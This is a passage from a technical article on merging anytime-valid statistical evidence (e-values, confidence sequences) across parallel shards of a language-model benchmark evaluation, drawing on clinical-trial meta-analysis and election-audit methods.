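Suppose that m is the true mean. Each $E_k(m)$ is then nonnegative and has an expected value of at most 1, because an e-process is an e-value at every stopping time. For independent quantities, the expected value of the product is the product of the expected values. Writing $\mathbb{E}$ for expected value,

$$\mathbb{E}[E(m)] = \mathbb{E}[E_1(m)]\times\dots\times\mathbb{E}[E_8(m)] \le 1,$$

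so the product is itself an e-value. Markov's inequality does the rest: a nonnegative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 reaches 1/α with probability at most α. As on one machine, the coordinator keeps every candidate whose product is below 1/α. The resulting set has coverage of at least 1 − α, with no limit theorem and no minimum shard size.

Several e-values that are each too small to reject a hypothesis can have a product large enough to reject it. Suppose the hypothesis is that accuracy is 0.65, and every shard bets that it is 0.70, so that a right answer multiplies the shard's wealth by 0.70/0.65 and a wrong answer by 0.30/0.35. A shard with 175 right answers out of 250 ends with an e-value of about 4.1, well short of the 20 needed to reject the hypothesis at α = 0.05. The product of eight such e-values is about 78,000. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*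 (2026) gives a smaller example, in which two laboratories obtain e-values of 7.3 and 8.7. Neither reaches 20, but their product is about 63.5.

Ramdas and Wang (2025) prove in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* that when every shard's evidence points the same way, with all e-values at least 1, no rule that is valid for every set of independent e-values gives a larger result than their product.

### A coordinator that watches every shard

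This proof requires each shard to stop independently of the others. If the coordinator halts shard 3 because the evidence from shards 1 and 2 already looks convincing, the stopped e-values are no longer independent, and the proof can't replace the expected value of their product with the product of their expected values. A second argument, which follows the product one answer at a time, covers this case.

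Suppose the coordinator logs the answers one by one, and the choice of which shard answers next depends only on answers already logged. When shard k answers, its factor in the product is multiplied by the payoff of one new bet, and the other seven factors stay the same. If m is the true mean, that payoff has an expected value of at most 1 given everything in the log, because the bet is fair or worse given the shard's own past, and the other shards' answers don't help predict its next one. So the product is never expected to grow, whichever shard answers.

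A test supermartingale is a nonnegative process that starts at 1 and never has an expected gain. Its value at any stopping time is an e-value, and here the stopping time may depend on the whole log. Ville's inequality also applies to the whole log, so the merged sets form a confidence sequence. The coordinator can check the merged result after every answer, halt one shard because of another, or move machine time between shards.

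In the running example, a machine using only its own results needs about 1,050 answers to show that accuracy exceeds 0.65. With a merged sequence of the same width, eight machines of equal speed show this after about 131 answers each.

When answers from two shards arrive together, the coordinator can log them in either order. ter Schure and Grünwald (2021), in *ALL-IN meta-analysis*, treat simultaneous clinical trial results this way. If one trial's bet pays 4 and another's pays 5, the combined score is their product, 20, as though the winnings from the first had been staked on the second.

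The coordinator's argument uses a slightly stronger property than the definition of an e-process. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) distinguishes plain from adaptive anytime validity. Plain anytime validity requires the stopped value to have an expected value of at most 1, as seen from the start of the run. Adaptive anytime validity also requires that, at any moment, the expected future value is no higher than the current value. The difference matters when a coordinator takes over a half-finished shard and counts only the growth from then on. That growth factor is an e-value for a test supermartingale, but not for some other e-processes. The normal-mixture process for a mean has the stronger property.

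Whether an e-process is valid can also depend on what information the coordinator uses to decide when to stop. In *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*, Choe and Ramdas (2024) tested whether a series of zeros and ones was random, using an e-process built from summaries of the data. This e-process is valid for stopping rules that use only those summaries. When they instead stopped at the first five zeros in a row in the raw data, the e-process averaged 1.39 over 10,000 repetitions. The series was random, so the expected value of a valid e-value would have been at most 1.

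A coordinator who reads individual answers could make the same mistake with a shard that reports such a process. The e-processes for a mean used here are valid relative to the full record of answers, so they stay valid when the coordinator reads individual answers or adds the records of independent shards.

### Mix over bets after multiplying

The product rule does not specify which e-process each shard should run, and the choice greatly affects the width of the merged interval. The normal-mixture interval averages over many values of λ, the size of the bet. The shards can average separately before the coordinator multiplies their results, or the coordinator can average once after multiplying.

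Suppose that all eight shards use the same λ. Each shard's wealth is then an exponential that depends only on its own total score and count. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the product is

$$\exp\{\lambda S(m) - \lambda^2 N/8\},$$

where N is the total number of answers and S(m) is the total score minus Nm. This is exactly what one machine would have obtained from the same N answers, so averaging over λ at this point reproduces the one-machine interval. With 2,000 answers and ρ = 500, the half-width is still 0.034. Splitting the evaluation has cost nothing. Each shard needs to send only two numbers, its count of right answers and its count of all answers, and the shards may be of any size. For e-processes without such a convenient formula, the shards can agree on a list of bets and report their wealth under each one. The coordinator then multiplies bet by bet across the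 shards and averages over the list at the end.

Now suppose each shard averages over λ before the results are multiplied, with its own constant ρ = 62.5, an eighth of 500. Averaging reduces the evidence because most of the initial weight goes to values of λ that turn out to be poor. For a shard with 250 answers, the reduction in log evidence is ½ log(312.5/62.5), or 0.80. It is the same for one machine with 2,000 answers and ρ = 500, ½ log(2,500/500). Across eight shards, the reductions add up to 6.4. To exclude a candidate mean, the exponents of the eight shards must therefore add up to log 20 + 6.4, about 9.4, whereas a single average after multiplying requires only 3.8.

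The merged half-width is then typically about 0.047, compared with 0.054 if all eight shards had exactly the same accuracy. Chance differences between the shards make the interval narrower because they count as evidence against every common mean. The result therefore appears more precise when the shards disagree more, which is odd for a margin of error.

| How the coordinator merges eight shards of 250 answers | Typical half-width |
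|---|---|
| Multiply first, then average over bets (ρ = 500) | 0.034 |
| Average in each shard, ρ = 140 (about the best choice) | 0.045 |
| Average in each shard, ρ = 62.5 | 0.047 |
| Average in each shard, ρ = 500 | 0.052 |

Better tuning recovers little of the loss. With separate averaging and ρ kept at a quarter of the shard size, the evaluation would need about 3,700 answers to reach a half-width of 0.034.

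When shards run one after another, a later shard's bet can also be based on results from the earlier ones. Vovk and Wang (2022), in *Merging sequential e-values via martingales*, call e-values sequential if each has an expected value of at most 1 given those before it, and show that the product of sequential e-values is also a valid e-value. In their simulation, the data came from a normal distribution with mean 0.3, and the hypothesis was a mean of 0. In long enough samples, strategies that updated the bet from earlier observations gathered evidence faster than a fixed bet on a mean of 0.1 or bets chosen at random. Each bet must be fixed before the data it is tested on arrive. Parallel shards would have to communicate during the run to use each other's results, so a single average at the end is simpler.

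The multiplied interval is wider than the one reported with the fixed-width average. Under the Chow–Robbins rule with d = 0.02, eight shards at accuracy 0.70 collect about 2,054 answers in total, and the coordinator reports ±0.02. Multiplying the evidence from the same answers gives ±0.034, which is 70% wider, but the guarantee holds for every sample size and stopping rule, and the shards can continue sampling. At accuracy 0.97, the shards collect only about 420 answers, and the normal-mixture interval is ±0.093, mainly because it assumes the worst-case variance.

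### Choosing each shard's best moment afterwards

A coordinator who logs all the shards together can look back and report the narrowest merged interval, just as an evaluator on one machine can. But the coordinator cannot validly choose a different moment for each shard, such as when its e-process was highest, and multiply the values from those moments. Eight shards of 250 answers have more than 10<sup>19</sup> possible combinations of moments, and the coordinator's log contains only 2,001 of them.

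A fair coin illustrates the problem. In each shard, a sceptic starts with one unit of money and bets all of it on heads at every toss. Each head doubles the money, and the first tail reduces it to zero. This wealth is an e-process for the hypothesis that the coin is fair, and it peaks just before the first tail. In a single shard, the peak reaches 32 only if the first five tosses are heads, which has probability 1/32. With eight shards, the product of the peaks reaches 32 if the eight opening runs of heads total at least five, which happens 81% of the time even though the coin is fair.

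The proof of the product rule fails here because a peak is not an e-value. In the coin example, the peak is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 4 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possible value contributes 1/2 to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite. Choe and Ramdas show that the expected running maximum often grows without limit for test martingales, the test supermartingales whose bets are exactly fair.

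The size of the error follows from Ville's inequality, which says that a peak reaches x with probability at most 1/x. The logarithm of a peak therefore behaves at worst like an exponential variable with mean 1, and the sum of K independent ones behaves at worst like a gamma variable with shape K. The probability that the product of K peaks reaches 1/α is at most

$$\alpha\sum_{j=0}^{K-1}\frac{(\log 1/\alpha)^j}{j!}.$$

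| Shards | Error bound if the product of peaks must reach 20 | Threshold that restores a 5% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 115 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 2,330 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 513,000 |

Long runs with small bets come close to these bounds. Shards of 250 answers stay below them because the e-processes have less time to reach a high peak, but the coordinator still no longer has a 5% guarantee.

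The last column gives a valid way to use the peaks. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) explains that 1 divided by the running maximum of an e-process is a p-value that stays valid under continual inspection. If the number of shards was fixed in advance, the coordinator can combine these p-values by Fisher's method, which amounts to comparing the product of the peaks with the higher threshold. The resulting interval is wide, with a half-width of roughly 0.07 in the running example if ρ = 62.5 in each shard.

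Another repair is to shrink each peak with an adjuster, such as the function √x − 1, which shrinks a peak of 100 to 9. If the peak reaches x with probability at most 1/x, the expected value of its square root is at most 2, so subtracting 1 leaves an e-value. Choe and Ramdas use adjusters for a different problem, where e-processes are valid only for stopping rules based on limited information, and they prove that any general solution to that problem requires some such shrinkage.

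### Adding shards and leaving them out

An evaluator who finds the merged result inconclusive can safely run a ninth shard, even though the decision depends on the results. Let E be the product so far and $E_9$ the e-value from the new shard. Given everything known when the evaluator decides to go ahead, $E_9$ has an expected value of at most 1 if the hypothesis is true, so the expected value of E × $E_9$ is at most E. If the evaluator decides against the new shard, the product stays at E. The option to add a shard therefore can't raise the product's overall expected value above 1. *The role of e-values in multiverse analysis* (2026) states the same result for two data sets, where the analyst decides whether to collect the second after seeing the first.

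Ramdas and Wang call this optional continuation. Different people can run the successive studies, and nobody has to plan the sequence in advance. In their example, good results from one country's vaccine trial persuade a second country to run its own, which persuades a third. Each country can multiply the running product by its own e-value and choose its own standard of proof.

Ordinary p-values don't allow this, because Fisher's method for combining them assumes that the set of tests was fixed in advance. ter Schure, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2020), in *The Safe Logrank Test*, point out that the method becomes invalid if the decision to run one test depends on the result of another. This is true even if the tests use entirely separate sets of patients, because the second p-value would not exist if the first had been discouraging.

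CureVac's Covid-19 vaccine trial shows the practical difference. The company counted 83 infections among vaccinated participants and 145 in the placebo group, and its planned analysis could not exclude an efficacy of 30%, which regulators wanted it to rule out. That analysis had used up the trial's error allowance, so adding more data to it would have broken the guarantee. ter Schure and Grünwald recalculated the result as a bet on 50% efficacy against 30%. Each infection in the placebo group multiplies the wealth by 1.13 and each one in the vaccine group by 0.81, which gives a total e-value of 1.84. A follow-up trial planned in this way would need an e-value of only about 22 to bring the product to their threshold of 40.

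Leaving out a finished shard because of its result, however, can invalidate the combined evidence. Before a shard runs, its e-value has an expected value of at most 1 because low outcomes offset high ones, and dropping the low ones removes that offset. Suppose an e-value is computed for each of eight shards of 250 answers, testing the true accuracy of 0.65 against an alternative of 0.70. The product of all eight reaches 20 in about one evaluation in 700. If the coordinator drops every shard whose e-value is below 1, the product of the rest reaches 20 in roughly 15% of evaluations.

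Ramdas and Wang therefore require that once someone decides to run an experiment, its e-value must enter the product, however small it is. A shard that crashes halfway should contribute the answers it had collected. The coordinator may omit the shard only if the reason is unrelated to its answers, such as a disk failure before anyone read them.

If one shard has an e-value of zero, the whole product becomes zero, however strong the evidence from the other shards. Normal-mixture e-values are never zero, but an all-or-nothing bet like the one on the coin can produce a zero. Ramdas and Wang suggest replacing each e-value $E_k$ with $(1+E_k)/2$, so that no shard can reduce the product by more than half. The coordinator has to choose this adjustment before seeing the results. In the earlier example with eight e-values of 4.1, it would reduce the product from 78,000 to about 1,750.

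When e-values are volatile, staking only part of the current wealth on each one can produce more evidence than multiplying them directly. Ramdas and Wang consider e-values that are equally likely to be 4 or 0 when the hypothesis is false. With eight shards, the plain product is zero unless all eight e-values are 4, which happens with probability 1/256. If the coordinator instead stakes a third of the current wealth on each shard, a 4 doubles the wealth and a 0 cuts it by a third. The wealth then reaches 20 if at least six of the eight e-values are 4, which happens about 14% of the time.

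### ALL-IN meta-analysis

Researchers have multiplied e-values from separate studies mainly in clinical trials. Trials of the same treatment resemble shards in that each has its own patients, staff and reasons for stopping. ALL-IN ("Anytime Live and Leading INterim") meta-analysis combines the trials' results by multiplying one e-value per trial, and it can include trials that are still running. The error guarantee holds as long as the calculation includes all the data available at the time.

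It was first used in trials of the BCG vaccine, which doctors have long given against tuberculosis. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, several groups began testing whether BCG also protected healthcare workers against the new virus. According to ter Schure and Grünwald, a steering committee set the smallest effect of interest at a 20% reduction in the risk of infection and the error rate at 0.0025, which meant that the combined e-value had to reach 400. It chose both numbers before any member had seen results. The committee also took outside advice on each trial's risk of bias and decided whether to include the trial before anyone in the discussion knew its results. This prevented the selective omission that would have invalidated the product. A statistician who stayed out of those meetings handled the data, and a dashboard updated the e-values for every calendar day with an infection.

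ter Schure, Amstutz and colleagues (2026), in *ALL-IN meta-analysis for flexibility and validity in prospective and retrospective evidence synthesis*, report that the collaboration could conclude by the end of 2020 that BCG had no clinically relevant benefit. No trial had finished by then. The conclusion came from interim data in two trials, one in South Africa, where a wave of infections had struck in June and July, and one in the Netherlands, where cases rose after the summer.

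A later synthesis of seven trials estimates a hazard ratio of 0.98, with a 95% anytime-valid interval from 0.76 to 1.27. The hazard ratio compares the risk of infection in the vaccinated and control groups at any given time. On a logarithmic scale, the interval extends 3.037 standard errors on each side of the estimate, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary interval. Matching the ordinary interval's precision would take about 2.4 times as much data, as it does for the normal-mixture interval in the running example. Ter Schure and colleagues reply that the average number of participants need not be much larger, because a valid conclusion can come much earlier in some cases and later in others.

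The seven-trial interval still includes 0.8, the hazard ratio for the 20% reduction that the committee had chosen as the smallest effect of interest, so on its own it doesn't rule out a benefit of that size. An ordinary interval with the same standard error would run from 0.83 to 1.16 and would rule it out. The medical conclusion therefore depends on which interval is used, and that choice depends on whether the trials' results influenced when they stopped and which trials took place.

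Five of the seven trials stopped recruiting early, which gave reason to suspect that disappointing results had played a part. According to ter Schure and colleagues, nobody can know for certain whether they did. If they did, only the anytime-valid interval keeps its guarantee, not the ordinary one.

A similar problem arises between trials when earlier results influence whether anyone starts a new one. Ter Schure and Grünwald named it accumulation bias, and it can work in either direction. If a promising first trial attracts replications while a disappointing one ends the research, the treatments that get a meta-analysis are mostly those that had a lucky start, so the combined estimates are too high. If researchers instead run further trials only when the first two disagree, every meta-analysis of an effective treatment includes a trial that failed to detect the effect, so the estimates are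 too low. In both cases, the bias is a side effect of sensibly consulting existing evidence before starting a trial, and it occurs even though nobody has hidden any data.

The same thing can happen with shards. Suppose an evaluator runs one shard of 250 questions and adds a second only if the first scores above the true accuracy of 0.70. About half of the evaluations get a second shard, and their combined accuracy averages 0.712. An anytime-valid interval doesn't remove this bias from the estimate, but it is wide enough that at most 5% of all evaluations ever produce an interval that misses the true accuracy. That limit covers all evaluations, including those that ended after one shard, so the error rate among those that went on to a second could in principle be as high as 10%.

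ter Schure and colleagues are clear about when the extra width is wasted. After the World Health Organization declared an mpox emergency in 2022, researchers launched five trials of the drug tecovirimat under a common protocol, each without regard to the results of the others. The outbreak has since subsided, two trials have finished without finding a clinically relevant effect, and further trials are unlikely. Results never influenced which trials took place, and there is little left to update. Ordinary intervals are valid here, and ALL-IN would only make them wider. An evaluator who fixes eight shards of 250 questions in advance, runs them all and looks once at the end is in the same position, and can report plus or minus 0.022 instead of 0.034.

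## What if the shards contain different kinds of question?

If every shard draws its questions from the whole bank, the model has the same true accuracy on every shard. Evaluators often split a bank by subject, language or difficulty instead. Suppose the model's true accuracy is 0.9 on a shard of easy questions and 0.5 on a shard of hard ones. The two shards count equally in the final score, so the target mean is 0.7.

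Each shard runs the fixed-width rule with d = 0.02 and the same local constant. The rule stops a shard after a number of answers proportional to the variance of its scores, which is 0.09 for the easy shard and 0.25 for the hard one. The easy shard therefore stops after about 432 answers and the hard one after about 1,200. Weighting the shard means by size gives

$$\frac{0.09\times 0.9 + 0.25\times 0.5}{0.09+0.25} = 0.606.$$

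The coordinator would report 0.606 ± 0.02, which misses the target mean by almost five half-widths. A smaller d makes this worse, because the interval shrinks around the same wrong value.

### Target weights and size weights

Size weights suited identical shards because, by Wald's identity, every question adds the common mean θ to the combined total on average.

When the shards differ, a question from shard j adds that shard's mean, $\theta_j$, to the total on average. Dividing the combined total by the combined count then gives the model's accuracy on the mix of questions the stopping rule produced, which in the example is 26% easy and 74% hard. Right-or-wrong scores vary most when accuracy is one half, so shards with accuracies near one half contribute more questions.

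The evaluator should instead fix a target weight $q_j$ for each shard before the run, and the coordinator should report the weighted sum of the shard means, $\sum_j q_j \bar X_j$. Hait stresses that the target weights define the score, while the sampling rates determine only which shards supply new information.

Fixed-width runs can use target weights too. If the evaluator chooses the local constants so that $\tilde a_j^2 = q_j a^2$, the mean of shard j has a variance of about $d^2/(q_j a^2)$ when the shard stops. The variance of the weighted sum is then

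$$\sum_j q_j^2\,\frac{d^2}{q_j a^2} = \frac{d^2}{a^2},$$

so plus or minus d again has about 95% coverage, however much the shards differ in mean or variance. In the example, the coordinator reports about 0.70 ± 0.02.

Target weights don't protect against stopping bias, however. Stopping after lucky streaks makes the easy shard's mean about 0.002 too high, which raises the final score by about 0.001. That error is harmless here, but the bias is larger when shards are short or accuracies are close to 1. Size weights can't remove the bias without changing the target, so the evaluator has to require more answers from each shard before it may stop.

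### A random split also makes the shards differ

An evaluator might hope to avoid the problem by shuffling the bank and cutting it into eight equal parts. This makes the shards similar but not identical. If the model always gives the same answer to the same question, the true accuracy of a random shard of 2,500 questions has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.21}{2{,}500}\left(1-\frac{2{,}500}{20{,}000}\right)} \approx 0.0086,$$

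or about 0.9 percentage points. The best and worst of the eight shards typically differ by about 2.6 points.

With 250 answers per shard, these differences hardly matter, because chance moves each shard's sample accuracy by about three times as much. They become visible when most of each shard's questions are sampled without repeats. Shekhar and Ramdas (2026), in *Tighter Confidence Intervals under Without Replacement Sampling via Empirical Rate Functions*, note that the classic Hoeffding interval does not shrink to zero as the sample approaches the whole population. Robert Serfling's 1974 correction narrows the interval by replacing the sample size n with n/(1 − (n − 1)/N), where N is the population size. For a shard of 2,500 questions, 250 answers count as 278, and 2,250 answers count as about 22,400.

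Confidence sequences can use the same effect. In *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) give each possible number of right answers in the population a starting weight and update the weights after each draw, as a Bayesian would. They keep every number whose starting weight is less than 1/α times its current weight. Coverage is valid for any starting weights, as long as none is zero. In their example, an urn holds 650 green and 350 red balls, and 61 draws are enough to conclude that most of the balls are green. After all 1,000 draws, the interval is a single point.

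If eight shards have different means, their intervals therefore shrink to eight different points. With uniform starting weights, each interval has a half-width of about 0.013 after 2,200 of the shard's 2,500 questions. At that stage, the intervals for the best and worst shards typically no longer overlap. A coordinator looking for a common mean inside all eight intervals then finds none, although each interval may well contain its own shard's mean.

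This conflict arises because each shard's interval describes its own 2,500 questions, while the coordinator wants the mean of all 20,000. If the split is random, the coordinator can avoid the conflict by treating the split as part of the random draw. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) analyses a fixed benchmark this way. The evaluator draws one random order of the questions from a recorded seed, and that order is the only source of randomness. If the eight shards are consecutive blocks of the shuffled bank, the next question from any shard is equally likely to be any question not yet asked, given the answers logged so far. The combined log is then a sample without repeats from the whole bank, even if the shards stop after different numbers of questions.

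The coordinator has to adjust the test of each candidate mean as fewer questions remain in the bank. If a bank of N questions has mean m and the first t answers include S right ones, the remaining questions have a mean of (Nm − S)/(N − t). For example, in a bank of 20,000 questions, a candidate mean of 0.70 implies 14,000 right answers. If the first 10,000 answers include 7,200 right ones, the other 10,000 must include 6,800, so the next answer has a mean of 0.68 under that hypothesis. This method estimates the score from one full pass through the bank, which can differ slightly from the model's average accuracy if its answers vary.

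None of this works when the shards are split by subject, because the next question from an algebra shard is always an algebra question and so is not a random draw from the bank.

### Sampling in the target proportions

If the shards contain different kinds of question, the coordinator can replace the separate samples with a single stream. For each question, it picks a shard at random, with probability equal to the shard's target weight, and then picks a question at random from that shard. Every score then has the target mean, $\sum_j q_j\theta_j$, so the ordinary one-machine interval applies, with a half-width of 0.034 at 2,000 answers. The coordinator can stop the whole stream at any time, but the shards can't stop separately, because that would change the mix of questions.

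Sampling at rates other than the target weights is sometimes easier, for instance because one machine is faster. If the coordinator picks shard j with probability $\pi_j$, multiplying each of its scores by $q_j/\pi_j$ restores the correct mean. Suppose three-quarters of the questions come from the hard shard, although the target weights are equal. Each hard score is multiplied by 2/3 and each easy score by 2. The weighted scores range from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, which doubles the half-width of the normal-mixture interval to 0.069. Hait notes that some newer betting methods don't need a known limit on these weights.

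Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, apply the one-stream design to individual questions. The test of a candidate mean m must allow for every set of question-level accuracies that averages m, so it remains valid when accuracy differs between questions. They use earlier models' results to predict which questions the new model will get right, and choose questions that should narrow the interval fastest. Poor predictions widen the interval but do not affect its coverage.

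Even so, choosing questions uniformly at random sometimes did as well or better in their experiments. One reason is that rarely chosen questions carry large weights, which limit the size of a safe bet. In their betting method, the largest positive bet against a mean of 0.70 is 0.59 under uniform sampling. If the coordinator chooses even one question at a tenth of the uniform rate, the limit falls to about 0.09 for every question.

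Another option is to keep the shard counts in proportion to the target weights. With eight equally weighted shards, the coordinator asks one question from each shard per round. With weights of 0.55, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, a round contains 11, 4, 3 and 2 questions. In an equal-weight round, the differences between the shard means and the target mean cancel, because

$$\sum_{j=1}^{8}(\theta_j-\theta)=0.$$

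The one-machine e-process for θ is therefore still valid at the end of every complete round, so the coordinator can inspect the results then and stop for any reason. The half-width at 2,000 answers is again 0.034. The cancellation fails if some shards stop before others.

Proportional counts also remove the random variation in the mix of questions. For shards with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.5, the variance per answer falls from 0.21 to 0.17, the average of the two shard variances. This makes an ordinary planned interval about 10% narrower. The normal-mixture interval stays the same width because it assumes a variance of 0.25 in either case.

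### Adding up separate shard intervals

If the shards must stop independently, each can maintain a confidence sequence for its own mean. The coordinator gives each of the J shards an error rate of α/J, so that all J sequences are correct together with probability at least 1 − α. The merged interval runs from the weighted sum of the shards' lower ends to the weighted sum of their upper ends.

In the running example, each shard's error rate is 0.05/8 = 0.00625. With 250 answers and ρ = 62.5, the normal-mixture formula gives each shard a half-width of 0.121. The merged half-width is the weighted average of these, so it is also 0.121. The evaluation has collected 2,000 answers, but the merged interval is no narrower than a single shard's.

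Most of the excess comes from adding the half-widths. Independent errors partly cancel when the coordinator averages the shard means, but the summed interval allows for all eight shards erring in the same direction by their full half-widths. For J equally weighted shards, Hait derives a merged interval that is √J times as wide as a single stream's, multiplied by a further factor for the stricter error rate. Here those factors are 2.83 (√8) and 1.24, so the interval is 3.5 times as wide. Matching the single stream's half-width of 0.034 would take about 24,700 answers, which is more than the number of questions in the bank.

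### Testing every combination of shard means

A method for auditing elections largely avoids this drawback while letting each shard stop separately. Auditors check a reported result by drawing paper ballots at random, and California requires each county to draw its own sample. Counties vote differently, so they have no common mean.

*Sequential Stratified Inference for the Mean* (Spertus, Sridhar and Stark, 2024) gives an example in which the usual large-sample test fails badly. There are two strata, the survey term for shards that are sampled separately. In each, 1% of the items are worth 0 and 99% are worth 0.505, so the mean is 0.5. If an auditor draws 50 items from each stratum, 37% of the combined samples contain no zeros. Those samples show no variation, and an auditor using a t-test would wrongly conclude that the mean exceeds 0.5.

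Their alternative is a union-of-intersections test. For a candidate target mean m, it works as follows.

1. List every combination of shard means whose weighted average is m. With two equally weighted shards and m = 0.60, the list includes 0.8 and 0.4, 0.7 and 0.5, and infinitely many others.
2. For each combination, compute an e-value for every shard against that shard's own mean in the combination, and multiply the results.
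3. Find the combination with the smallest product.
4. Exclude m only if this smallest product is at least 1/α.

If m is the true target mean, the true combination of shard means is on the list. By the product rule for independent shards, the product for that combination reaches 20 with probability at most 0.05. The smallest product on the list can't be larger, so the test wrongly excludes m at most 5% of the time. The name comes from logic, because each combination is an intersection of claims about all the shards and the candidate m is the union of those intersections.

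Suppose the easy shard has 225 right answers out of 250 and the hard shard has 125 out of 250. Each shard uses the normal mixture with ρ = 62.5. For m = 0.60, the smallest product is about 596, at shard means of 0.8 and 0.4, so the test excludes 0.60. For m = 0.70, the smallest product is 0.2, at shard means of 0.9 and 0.5, so the test keeps 0.70. A coordinator who assumed a common mean would test 0.70 in both shards, get a product of about 16 trillion, and exclude the correct value.

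With the normal mixture, no search over combinations is necessary. If shard k has target weight $w_k$, $n_k$ answers and tuning constant $\rho_k$, the interval is centred on the target-weighted average of the shard means, and its half-width is at most

$$\sqrt{\left(\log\frac1\alpha+\frac12\sum_k\log\frac{n_k+\rho_k}{\rho_k}\right)\sum_k\frac{w_k^2\,(n_k+\rho_k)}{2n_k^2}}.$$

For eight shards of 250 answers each, this gives 0.054. That is wider than the 0.047 typical when the coordinator assumes a common mean, but it no longer depends on how much the shards differ.

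| Design | Half-width at 2,000 answers | Answers needed for 0.034 | Can shards stop separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stream from the target mix | 0.034 | 2,000 | No |
| Counts in proportion to target weights | 0.034 | 2,000 | No |
| Union-of-intersections test | 0.054 | 5,000 | Yes |
| Sum of separate shard intervals | 0.121 | 24,700 | Yes |

Spertus and colleagues explain why multiplying e-values works better than summing separate intervals. To exclude a value with separate intervals at a joint error rate of 5%, each of eight shards needs an e-value of about 156 against its own mean, whereas the product of eight e-values reaches the required 20 if each is about 1.45. But the evidence has to grow against every combination of shard means, including those in which some shards fit the data perfectly.

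The choice of bets therefore matters more than it does on one machine. Spertus and colleagues multiply a shard's wealth by $1+\lambda(X-\eta)$ after each score X, where η is the mean under test and λ is the bet. Suppose every question in two shards scores 0.55, the evaluator wants to show that the average exceeds 0.5, and λ is always 0.5. The evaluator must exclude several combinations of shard means, including a mean of 1 in one shard and 0 in the other. For that combination, each round of one question per shard multiplies the combined wealth by 0.775 × 1.275 = 0.988, so the wealth keeps shrinking and the test never succeeds. This failure depends on the scores and the bet, although their appendix presents it as applying to any score between 0.5 and 1. If every question scores 0.60 instead, the factor is 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04, and the wealth passes 20 after 77 rounds.

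Letting the bets vary with the combination under test solves the problem, but it takes more computing. In simulated two-stratum audits, Spertus and colleagues divided the possible combinations into bands and chose separate bets for each band. With one band, every run reached the limit of 400 draws. The average fell to 92 draws with ten bands and 55 with 500, while the running time rose from 0.3 to 99 seconds. The test usually needed fewer draws than summed bounds, even though those bounds were not corrected for multiple shards. This advantage disappeared when neither the bets nor the order of sampling depended on the combination.

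Bets in one shard can also use results from other shards. Turner and Grünwald (2023) call this cross-talk in *Safe Sequential Testing and Effect Estimation in Stratified Count Data*. If a treatment is likely to have the same relative effect in every group of patients, an estimate from all the groups can guide the bets in each one. A wrong guess about the common effect slows the test but doesn't make it invalid.

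Separate sampling can be faster than a single stream when scores vary little within shards. Suppose every question in one shard scores 0.3, every question in the other scores 0.8, and the evaluator wants to show that the average of 0.55 exceeds 0.5. With the best possible bets, which require knowing the scores in advance, the formulas of Spertus and colleagues give 64 questions for the stratified test and an average of about 147 for a single stream. The single stream needs more because the shard each question comes from varies randomly. Scores on right-or-wrong questions usually vary too much within shards to give an advantage this large.

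### Hait's simulation and the PromptEval replay

Hait's experiments measure the penalty for using separate intervals when the goal is to compare two AI systems. In each paired evaluation, both systems answer the same question, and the run stops when the interval for their difference in accuracy excludes zero. The simulation has four strata with target weights of 0.55, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. The better system leads by 0.03 to 0.12 depending on the stratum, and by 0.073 overall.

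With separate normal-mixture intervals, which assume the worst-case variance, sampling the strata equally took a median of 9,180 paired evaluations, and sampling in proportion to the target weights took 8,280. The best allocation took 7,980. It sampled each stratum in proportion to $q_j^{2/3}$, which minimizes the sum of the half-widths. This gives the largest stratum about 44% of the evaluations, below its target weight of 55%, because a small stratum with few answers has a very wide interval.

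Intervals that adapt to the observed variance cut the median to 4,520 paired evaluations. Dropping the separate intervals and sampling a single stream at the target rates cut it to 965. Sampling more often from strata where the systems' answers tended to differ, and reweighting the results, reduced it further to 765.

Hait checked the separate intervals after every 40 evaluations but the single stream after every 10. This difference explains little of the gap, because the medians rose only to 1,005 and 805 when Hait checked the single stream after every 100.

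For real data, Hait used PromptEval, a public data set from 2024 that records how 15 language models answered the questions in the MMLU benchmark. MMLU has 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, and PromptEval includes answers under 100 prompt wordings. Hait drew question-and-prompt pairs from these records at random, with replacement, to simulate a new evaluation of the two leading models, Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. With all subjects weighted equally, their scores were 0.797 and 0.699.

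Maintaining a separate interval for each subject took a median of 30,385 paired evaluations under the best allocation, compared with 305 for a single stream. Both were checked after every 100 evaluations, and every run picked the correct model. The ratio is about 100, while the √J penalty alone predicts 57. The stricter error rate for each subject also increases the ratio.

Reweighting the strata to sample more from those with larger differences was counterproductive here. It raised the single stream's median from 305 to 405, because the weights reached about 1.9 and widened the interval. In the four-stratum simulation, the weights reached only 1.54, and the lower variance more than made up for the wider range.

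Hait also tested designs between one overall score and 57 separate ones. The evaluator chooses three target mixes in advance: equal weight for each subject, weight by number of questions, and double weight for scientific and quantitative subjects. One stream of questions can then serve all three.

| What the evaluator can conclude | Median paired evaluations |
|---|---|
| Which model is better on one chosen mix | 185–205 |
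| One model is better on all three mixes | 285 |
| An interval for the difference on each of the three mixes | 445 |
| An interval for the difference in each of 57 subjects | 23,985–30,385 |

Claiming that one model is better on all three mixes requires no stricter error rate for each test. If the model fails to lead on at least one mix, the claim would be made only if the test for that mix was wrong. If the model leads on all three, it also leads on any mixture of them. Reporting three intervals does require splitting the error rate, because any of the three could be wrong.

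The 99% saving applies to this pair of models and this way of handling the subjects. Hait chose the pair after seeing the full ranking, and their ten-percentage-point gap is easy to detect. Hait acknowledges that summed intervals are a deliberately conservative comparison if the evaluator wants only one overall score, and leaves a numerical comparison with Spertus and colleagues' method to future work.

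The normal-mixture formulas suggest that, with 57 equal shards and ρ set to a quarter of the shard size, summed intervals would need about 118 times as many answers as a single stream to reach the same half-width. The union-of-intersections test would need about 13 times as many. An evaluator who lets each subject stop separately could therefore probably get much of the reported saving too.

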